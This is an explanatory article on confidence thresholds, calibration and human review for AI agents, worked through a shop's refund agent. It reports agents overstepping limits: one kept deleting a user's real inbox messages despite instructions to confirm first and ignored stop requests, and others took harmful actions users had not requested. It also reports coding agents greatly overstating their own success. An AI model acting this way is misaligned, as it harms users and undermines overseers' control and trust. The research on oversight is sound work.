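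The cost-based threshold is much older than language models. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify an input, which is to decline whenever the expected cost of its best guess is higher than the cost of declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which an error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, so the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Whether it is 88% or 96% sure doesn't matter, because the decision is the same. The shop can likewise use coarse estimates, as long as they are accurate around 0.958.

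Chow's rule requires a penalty for declining a case. Selective prediction uses a target instead. A company might automate as many decisions as possible while keeping errors to at most 2% of those it accepts without review. Or it might fix the share of cases to automate and minimise the errors among them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts the cases with the lowest expected loss, up to some cut-off.

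The cut-offs can differ, though. Suppose 800 refunds a day have a 99% chance of being right and 100 have a 94% chance. The agent could pay all 900 and get only 1.6% of them wrong, which meets the 2% target. The cost rule would send the 100 less certain cases to an employee, because each review saves 2.88 euros on average and costs 2. A target error rate is useful when nobody can agree on what an error costs, but it may let the agent skip reviews that would save more than they cost.

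The second later version, learning to defer, takes account of who receives the case. The expert may do poorly on cases the model handles well, or may have information the model lacks. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) considers a system that can hand a decision to a particular expert. If all errors are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the system should hand over the decision whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Chow's rule is the special case in which every handover carries the same penalty.

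The catch rate r is a simple way to include the expert in the shop's formula, but a single r hides how much more often employees catch some problems than others. Suppose they catch 90% of double refunds, because the payment history shows them, but only 10% of faked photos. The confidence threshold would be 0.972 for possible double refunds and 0.75 for possible fakes. Reviewers should then spend most of their time on possible double refunds, even if faked photos worry the shop more. The shop would do better to look for another way to detect fakes.

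Mozannar and Sontag go further and train the model together with the rule for handing cases to an expert. A model with limited capacity can then concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly. Most companies that rent a large language model can't retrain it for their own reviewers, but they can measure r separately for each type of error.

### Checking the threshold against the staff

The cost formula doesn't determine how many cases will fall below the threshold. If the agent escalates 12% of the 1,000 daily requests, reviewing those 120 cases takes one employee a full 8-hour working day and costs 240 euros.

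Suppose instead that 200 requests fall below 0.958. Reviewing them would take more than 13 hours. With only one reviewer, the shop would have to lower the threshold until 120 cases remain, say to 0.93. Reviewing a case at that threshold saves 0.07 × 0.6 × 80 = 3.36 euros and costs 2 euros, so hiring a second reviewer for part of the day would save money. Franc and colleagues show that if many cases have the same score and there is time to review only some of them, choosing among them at random is as good as any other choice.

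According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow solved the version with a fixed limit on rejections in 1957. Lonkar combines such a limit, in cases or reviewer hours, with a maximum error rate. If no threshold satisfies both, the system isn't ready to act alone, and the company must not relax the threshold after seeing the test results. This is stricter than many companies would be under pressure, but it prevents them from accepting more errors because they are short of reviewers.

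The catch rate may also fall as the queue grows. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 cases and then gets steadily worse. When the system escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of the actions. With a reviewer who could handle 50 cases before tiring, the best rate was 72%. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the shop can't rely on these percentages, but the simulation shows why r and τ depend on each other. The shop should measure its catch rate at the workload that the threshold will produce, including the 120th case of the day.

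### Small doubts add up over many steps

A confidence threshold that looks strict for one action can be much too loose for a long task. A refund takes about five steps, but some tasks take far more. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, the agent completes it only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Raising that to 95% would require a 99.74% chance of success at each step.

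The same arithmetic applies to interruptions. If each step has a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, about a third of all 20-step tasks will stop at least once. *LEASH* (2026), a method for agents that operate a computer through its screen, allows for this when setting its thresholds. It takes the most uncertain step of each past task and sets the threshold so that the intended share of tasks exceeds it. Using the scores of individual steps instead would typically escalate more tasks than intended. (LEASH hands tasks to a stronger AI model, not to a person, but the problem is the same.)

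Real steps are rarely independent. If we know only that each of the 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time overall, the task could succeed anywhere from 60% to 98% of the time. It succeeds 98% of the time if the errors all occur in the same few tasks, for instance because a misread order number ruins every later step, and 60% of the time if each error spoils a different task. The 67% is exact if each step has a 98% chance of success given that all earlier steps went well. Agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, so a failed step doesn't always mean a failed task.

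Dependence between steps also makes the confidence scores harder to use. After the agent opens the wrong customer's order, high confidence in each later step may be justified, since the amount matches that order and the card matches that customer. Every score is high, but the refund goes to the wrong person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that accurate confidence at each step does not guarantee accurate confidence for the whole task, because correcting each step's confidence separately ignores how the steps depend on each other.

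Reviewing some actions is also more valuable when errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this by letting the harm of an unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In one example, the basic harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, so the lowest-cost policy would be to review nothing if errors didn't spread. When errors do spread, the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why "each mistake does little harm" is a weak argument against reviewing an agent that builds on its own earlier work.

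### Asking once, at the plan

If the same doubt affects many steps, it is cheaper to settle it before the first step. Suppose an agent has to change 20 customer records and isn't sure whether "inactive customers" means those with no orders for one year or for two. An employee can answer that in one 4-minute review, which costs 2 euros. Reviewing each change separately would take 80 minutes and cost 40 euros, and the agent might have changed several records before anyone noticed the misunderstanding.

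An early question can't resolve doubts that arise only during the work, such as when a delivery record contradicts the customer's photo. It also depends on a reader who notices flaws in plans, and the participants in He and colleagues' experiment mostly missed them. LEASH therefore uses two gates. The first checks the task before the agent starts and, if the task passes, the second checks each action.

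The agent can also keep one running estimate of whether the whole task will succeed. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model updates such an estimate from signs of uncertainty as it works, and hands over to a stronger model once handing over has the higher expected value. The paper distinguishes a simple threshold, which compares handing over now with carrying on alone, from the optimal threshold, which also considers handing over later. In simulations the two thresholds differed, and the method failed when the estimates were badly calibrated. For the shop, a running estimate would be most useful just before the payment, when the agent has read all the records and can still change course freely.

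### KnowNo, a robot that asks when several options remain

All these rules need a probability, and language models' probabilities are often wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee even when they are. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In the paper's main example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

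KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collected 400 example situations and marked the correct option in each. For every example, they recorded how far the model's probability for the correct option fell short of 1.
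3. They sorted these shortfalls and chose a cut-off large enough to cover the desired share of examples. For a target of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st smallest of the 400.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose shortfall is within the cut-off. If one option remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

If the cut-off is 0.7, for instance, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.8 and the metal one 0.1, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.35, it keeps both bowls and asks a person.

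The correct option is guaranteed to be among those kept in at least the chosen share of new situations. Ren and colleagues made the cut-off slightly stricter so that this holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 examples they collected. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but a poor model keeps more options, so the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options whatever they were, KnowNo still met its 85% target for choosing correctly but asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for a better model.

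For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step anywhere in the sequence. Its threshold, like LEASH's, is therefore set by the worst moment of each task.

The table shows the tests on real robots. The baseline uses the same model but adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold so that both methods should choose correctly about equally often.

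| Test | Method | Chose correctly | Completed the task | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Baseline | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, one step, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Baseline | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the baselines across their experiments. It still asked for help in nearly every sorting trial, partly because they had withheld some of the person's preferences from the robot. In the kitchen, it chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of a step, not whether the arm carries it out.

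The guarantee also requires that new situations come from the same source as the 400 examples, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that the person answers correctly when asked. The last condition is a serious one for the shop. If people answered wrongly in one in ten of the kitchen trials where the robot asked, the share of correct choices could fall from 87% to about 80%, below the target. Conformal prediction also doesn't weigh costs, so it can't show whether the success rate the user picks, such as 85%, is sensible for a given loss.

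### What has changed for language-model agents

KnowNo turned planning into a multiple-choice test. This is harder to do for an agent that writes emails or code, because correct answers can take too many forms to list. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that much earlier work avoided this problem by using only multiple-choice tasks or numerical grades. Newer methods let the model give one free-form answer or none, and try to limit how often the answers it gives are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes this approach too.

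Some methods limit the chance, across all cases, that the model answers and is wrong. If the shop's agent acted alone in only 10% of cases, a 2% limit of this kind would allow one in five of its unreviewed refunds to be wrong. The geometry paper argues for limiting the error rate among the answers given, and a company should ask a supplier for that figure.

An average can also hide poor performance in one group. A refund agent could meet a 95% target overall with 97% for lamps and only 70% for furniture. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when AI models that have discussed a problem should pass it to a person. It tests this on multiple-choice questions and states that the method guarantees nothing for an individual case or subgroup. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) partly addresses this problem by applying a related technique to agents' tool calls and controlling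 the risk separately for each role.

Long tasks remain difficult because an agent's early decisions change the situations it meets later, which then no longer resemble the calibration examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* concludes that standard conformal methods don't directly cover tasks where each step depends on the history. KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, which helps when tasks are short and similar, as refunds are. The shop could treat each finished case as one example, but it would need new examples whenever the products, the refund rules or the tricks dishonest customers use changed.

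The easiest part of KnowNo for the shop to adopt is asking when several readings of a request remain plausible, as with "please remove my details". These questions should go to the customer, because an employee can only guess what the customer meant. Asking the customer takes almost none of the shop's resources, and the answer is far more likely to be right than an employee's guess. Employees can then spend their 8 hours on cases where the request is clear but what the shop owes is not.

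## Testing whether the agent's confidence can be trusted

The shop's threshold of 0.958 works only if refunds that the agent rates at 0.97 are right about 97% of the time. This match between stated confidence and actual success is called calibration. The agent's confidence also has to be lower for wrong refunds than for right ones, or the shop can't use it to pick out the refunds worth reviewing. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so the shop has to run both.

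### Where a confidence number comes from

| Source | What the number is | Extra cost per case | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to produce each piece of text in its action | None, if the supplier reveals them | They reflect the wording as well as the decision, and the result depends on how one combines the steps |
| Stated confidence | A percentage the agent gives when asked | A few words, or one more model call | It is usually too high and often takes only a few round values |
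| Repeated attempts | How far several runs of the same task agree | Several complete runs | The agent can make the same mistake every time |
| Separate verifier | Another model call's estimate that the work is right | One more review by a model | Plausible-looking work can mislead it too |
| Past success rate | The share of similar earlier cases that were right | Checking those earlier cases | Every case in the group gets the same number |

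The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a score separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful task has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared token probabilities, self-assessment and repeated attempts as sources of confidence scores. They used five models and four sets of tasks, three of them in customer service (retail, airline and telecom). The average AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for repeated attempts. These averages overstate performance because they use whichever variant of each source turned out best for each model and task set.

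No source of confidence estimates was reliable everywhere. For one model on the telecom tasks, averaging the token probabilities over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using the first step alone gave 0.23, far worse than chance. Agreement between repeated attempts was a very poor guide for GPT-4o-mini on the same tasks, because it succeeded in only 11% of them and the runs that agreed were mostly wrong. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) tested stated confidence on airline and retail tasks and found it close to chance, at 0.49 and 0.52.

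Repeated attempts are also harder to use with an agent that pays out money, because the extra runs have to stop before the payment. Otherwise, the shop would refund the same lamp several times.

### A calibration test on 1,000 refunds

To test calibration, the shop takes past refunds for which it knows the right answer and sorts them into bands by the agent's stated confidence. It then compares the average confidence in each band with the share of refunds that were right. Suppose 1,000 refunds give this result:

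| Average stated confidence | Refunds | Right | Actual success | Gap | At a threshold of 0.958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 594 | 0.99 | 0 | Agent pays |
| 0.97 | 300 | 270 | 0.90 | 0.07 | Agent pays |
| 0.85 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | Employee reviews |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Here it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.026. The total is small, but most of it comes from the band just above the threshold, where miscalibration does the most damage.

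If the agent's true success rate were 0.97, the shop would expect nine wrong refunds among the 300, at a cost of 720 euros. It gets 30, which cost 2,400 euros, 1,680 more than the agent's confidence implied. Reviewing the 300 refunds would have cost 600 euros and, since reviewers catch only 60% of errors, prevented 18 errors worth 1,440 euros. The poor calibration therefore costs the shop the difference, 840 euros per 1,000 refunds.

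The simplest fix is to treat a stated 0.97 as 0.90, which moves all 300 refunds in that band below the threshold. The review queue then grows from 100 cases to 400, or nearly 27 hours of work. Reviewers have to check all 300 added refunds because the correction doesn't show which 30 are wrong.

The test's results depend heavily on who decides which refunds were right. Ordinary reviews miss 40% of errors, so they would find only 18 of the 30 wrong refunds, and the band would appear to be 94% right. An employee should instead work out each refund from the records without seeing the agent's decision. The sample must also include refunds the agent paid on its own, or the shop will learn nothing about the cases above the threshold.

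The number of cases matters too. With 270 of 300 right, the true success rate is probably between 86% and 93%, clearly below the 0.958 threshold. With 27 of 30 right, it could be from about 74% to 97%, so the shop couldn't tell whether the band belongs above or below the threshold.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average, which is another reason to test each product group separately. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used how often eight models escalated to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. For particular groups of cases, though, the estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low (in loan approvals) or 27 too high (in content moderation).

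### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the coverage and risk at each confidence threshold the shop could choose. Coverage is the share of cases that the agent handles without a person, and risk is the error rate among those cases. In the refund test, the error rate was 1.0% if the agent handled only the 60% of cases it was most confident about, 4.0% if it handled 90%, and 5.6% if it handled all of them. The threshold of 0.958 gives 90% coverage. If the agent's stated confidence had been accurate, the error rate at that threshold would have been 1.7%.

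*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a test on 1,218 prompts. The model got 7.3% of its answers wrong overall, but only 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident about. It made no errors in the 427 answers (35%) it was most confident about, though a true error rate of up to about 0.7% would be consistent with that result.

The curve depends only on how the confidence ranks the cases, so it can reveal a problem that the calibration error misses. Suppose the agent gave every refund a confidence of 0.944, the overall success rate in the test. Its calibration error would be zero, but the curve would be flat at 5.6%, because the shop would have no way to choose which refunds to review. Using the past success rate of similar tasks as the only source of confidence has this weakness.

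Curves also allow a fair comparison between sources of confidence scores. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small model checked its own multiple-choice answers. On one benchmark, the error rate at 80% coverage was 27.1% with this self-check and 36.9% with a score based on average token probabilities. On another, the gain was smaller, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a different token-probability score did better, at 37.5%.

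### Testing the threshold on new cases

A threshold that looks good on the cases used to choose it may do worse on new ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) guarded against this when it tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers chose a threshold for each system using half of the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half.

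One test required at least 76% of verdicts to be right after human review, with 95% statistical confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6% because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence did this, so a team can't infer one from the other.

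GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of its cases to review and got an estimated 76.2% right, but with 375 test cases the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no confidence threshold met the requirement except one that sent every case to review.

Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above each target when they chose the thresholds. With this margin, 95% of the thresholds met their targets on new cases, compared with 46% without it. The results assume that reviewers correctly settle 90% of the cases they receive, but nobody measured this. A 76% target is far too low for refunds, but the shop can copy the procedure.

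### Confidence before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents greatly overestimated their success. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 difficult software tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. After seeing the finished code, the second agents predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, but the actual rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

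*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on research questions that took many web searches. Each agent stated its confidence at every step. Halfway through, the average confidence was 77%, while only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still far too high. But the final confidence distinguished successful attempts from failed ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85.

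The table shows the AUROC at different points in the task. The command-line tasks are a second test by Li and colleagues.

| Tasks | Model | Before | Halfway | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Web research (Li and colleagues) | Average of five models | Not tested | 0.60 | 0.85 |
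| Command line (Li and colleagues) | GLM-4.7 | Not tested | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| | Qwen3.5-122B | Not tested | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | Not tested | 0.66 | 0.85 |

In Li and colleagues' tests, confidence at the end of the task predicted success best. In the coding study, estimates made beforehand were slightly better for all three models, but not significantly so, and all the estimates performed fairly poorly. Confidence during the task has the least support as a predictor. Kaddour and colleagues found that it usually fell as the work went on, by almost as much in successful attempts as in failed ones.

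Li and colleagues attribute the weak midway results to changes of direction. On their hardest set of questions, agents switched to a new line of search in at least 87% of attempts, so their early confidence often referred to an approach they later dropped. Midway confidence was more informative in command-line work, where earlier actions constrain later ones. The low values after execution in the coding study may instead occur because plausible code reassures the agent that checks it.

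Telling the checking agent to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence in both good and bad code, and simply rescaling the original estimates worked far better.

Pooling all the steps of a task can make an agent's confidence look more reliable than it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports tests with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, in which the pooled average hid overconfidence late in the task. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

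For refunds, the best time to ask the agent how confident it is is probably after it has read all the records and just before it pays. By then the research is finished, as it was at the end of Li and colleagues' tasks, but the shop can still stop the payment. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, and the studies don't cover the newest models, so the shop needs to test its own agent.

### What breaks a tested threshold

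A new model can invalidate the threshold even if it is more accurate. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six small models that decide when to offer a user help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% differed more than threefold between them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that an update can raise average accuracy but make individual cases worse, and that no single signal predicts which ones. If the shop uses a verifier, updates to the verifier need testing too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends rejecting a new version that gives more than half of the test cases the same score.

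Changing the prompt may be enough to make a confidence threshold unreliable. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold was meant to keep the error rate at or below 10%, but the rate rose to 20.3% with a new prompt that asked the model to reason. Refitting the threshold on examples with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%.

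The tasks can also change, for instance when the shop starts selling furniture. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), about 50 labelled examples of the new tasks can restore most of a model's calibration. Those examples may correct a broad shift in calibration, but they can't confirm a threshold of 0.958, because 50 refunds at that success rate contain only about two errors.

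Rare, severe errors hardly affect the calibration error. Suppose the shop let the agent delete accounts on its own, and the test included ten deletions, each with a stated confidence of 0.99. If eight of them were right, the calibration error would rise by only about 0.002. The two wrongful deletions would cost 10,000 euros, more than twice as much as all 56 wrong refunds in the test. Chatrath and colleagues therefore allow for a separate limit on the probability of a severe error.

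Training can also raise a model's confidence. Many reasoning models learn from a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In one experiment in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training raised a model's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model was very confident even in its wrong answers.

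*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes adding a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the average penalty is 0.090 if it states 0.90 and 0.095 if it states 0.97, so it no longer benefits from exaggerating.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied such a penalty to the final outcome of multi-step tasks. The calibration error of a small Qwen model playing a text game about household chores fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the model learning that it usually failed. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Its confidence became only somewhat better at ranking steps by their chance of success. Among the most confident tenth of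 early steps, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

A company can end up with an overconfident agent without training anything. If it compares five products and buys the one that escalates least, it may be choosing the one that states the highest confidence. The same can happen if employees keep rewording the prompt until the review queue shrinks.

### Fixed rules or confidence

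Confidence can mislead in so many ways that the shop could reasonably question whether to use it at all. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support system for supercomputer users, notes that thresholds are hard to apply when confidence doesn't match correctness. The system's designers required human review of every reply to a support ticket, every change to the knowledge base and every repair the system generates. Such rules are easy to explain and check, and they stay the same when the model changes.

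Companies often lack data on calibration, which is how closely an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, examined twelve benchmarks for agents that work with maps and satellite images, and none measured calibration. They propose that an agent should have to report its calibration error and risk-coverage curve before it moves to a higher level on their autonomy ladder.

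The drawback of a fixed rule is that it treats all cases in a class alike. Refunds under 100 euros are a fairly safe class, but some of them involve a faked photo or a delivery record that contradicts the customer. The shop could write a rule for each problem it has already seen, though not for those it hasn't. A confidence score might pick up some of these unusual cases, and the test results show what that would be worth per 1,000 refunds:

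| Rule for small refunds | Reviews | Wrong refunds paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay all of them | 0 | 56 | 4,480 euros |
| Review all of them | 1,000 | about 22 | 3,792 euros |
| Review if stated confidence is below 0.958 | 100 | 44 | 3,720 euros |
| Review if corrected confidence is below 0.958 | 400 | 26 | 2,880 euros |

Even the badly calibrated score does slightly better than either fixed rule, and it requires only a tenth of the reviews that the stricter rule does. The advantage is large once the shop corrects the score. It comes from how the score ranks refunds, since reviewing 400 refunds picked at random would cost about 4,205 euros. If the ranking were as poor as those in the coding study, most of the benefit would disappear.

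The two approaches work best together if the fixed rules come first, as they do with the shop's approval floor. If the shop's confidence score is worthless, the damage is limited to small refunds. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) also puts fixed rules first, and its system asks for clarification when confidence is low.

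## Making the human check work

With its corrected confidence scores, the shop sends 400 of every 1,000 small refunds to an employee. The savings depend on employees catching 60% of the errors, which the shop has so far only assumed. In recent experiments, people caught from 14% to 76% of the errors or harmful actions they were shown. The experiments used different tasks, and they also differed in when people did the check, what evidence was on the screen and how many requests people had already answered.

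### What each kind of check can still prevent

| Kind of check | What it can still prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action beforehand | All harm from that action, even if irreversible | Missing steps, and harm that builds up over several innocent-looking actions |
| Watching, with the power to interrupt | The rest of a task that is going wrong | Anything the agent does before the person reacts |
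| Checking a finished result | Harm from a result that nobody has used or sent yet | Damage done along the way |
| Auditing a sample later | Repeats of a mistake | The mistakes in the sample, which have already happened |

Interrupting an agent works only if a person can react in time, though it looks like the most flexible of these options. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. The shop's agent can pay a refund within seconds, too fast for a person watching to stop it.

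The one-hour hold on payments lets an employee look at the whole case, including any earlier refund on the order, and still cancel the payment. This combines the wide view of a result check with the protection of an approval. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors. If the agent read another customer's records while processing a correct refund, the finished case might not show it.

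An audit can quickly reveal a rise in the agent's error rate. The agent pays 600 of the 1,000 refunds alone and gets about six wrong. If an employee works out 20 of the 600 from scratch each day, the audit will find a wrong refund about once a week, which hardly justifies the 80 minutes it takes each day. But if a new kind of faked photo pushed the error rate to 10%, the same audit would have an 88% chance of finding at least one wrong refund on the first day (1 − 0.9²⁰).

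### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest direct test of people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about auto mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it had no effect, since only the text had changed.

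The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures for the overlap between the two give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column matters for anyone who plans to have a person check whatever a program lets through. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed (about 5%), compared with 15% of those it caught. Using the testers and the classifier together would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the classifier missed were apparently hard for people to catch too, so having a person review the same text would have added almost nothing.

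Attention also fell during the session. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If the shop's reviewers declined in the same proportion, their rate would fall from 60% to about 18% by the fiftieth refund, and one employee may handle 120 refunds a day. The real decline may be smaller, because a four-minute refund review is a different task from a quick click on a prompt.

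There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% everywhere. Anthropic sells the product that did well. The testers weren't risking their own code, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so the testers who had seen 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The announcement also doesn't report how often either side wrongly blocked commands in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, only a very large bias could explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

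### Serious harm in flagged sessions

The same announcement compares manual approval with auto mode in real use in May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

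Users chose their mode rather than being assigned one at random, and those who approve each action by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The grader was also a model, and if it tends to miss the same harms as the classifier, auto mode will look safer than it is.

The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 30 of every 10,000 in auto mode. Serious unintended harm would then occur in 0.63 manual sessions and 0.72 auto mode sessions per 10,000, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the experiment, which has different weaknesses.

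Together, the two results make it likely that the classifier does better than a typical developer clicking through prompts. They don't show that it does better than an attentive person who knows the system, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

Approval fatigue occurs when people lose attention because they have to approve many mostly harmless requests. A single-session experiment can't show whether it builds up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for it in open-source software, where a person often reviews an agent's proposed code change before it is added to the project. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

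Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Proposed changes also waited longer for a review, probably because queues grew rather than because people read more slowly. However, 28% of the reviewers became less approving.

Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' work because the agents improved, which would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues have no direct measure of code quality, but they give evidence that this isn't the full explanation. A reviewer's experience predicted approval but the calendar date hardly did, and the date should have mattered if better agents were the cause. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects also fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't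 becoming more lenient in general.

Their third argument, based on the drop in comments, is less convincing because reviewers who want fewer changes have less to write, however carefully they read. The study therefore shows that reviewers drifted towards approval, but not how much of that drift was due to carelessness.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, not growing trust. Some people respond by turning off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's August announcement, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Without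 an automated reviewer, then, many users would in practice have no review.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced Claude Code users are more likely than new users to let it run without approving each action, but they still supervise it and interrupt it more often, according to Anthropic's field study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

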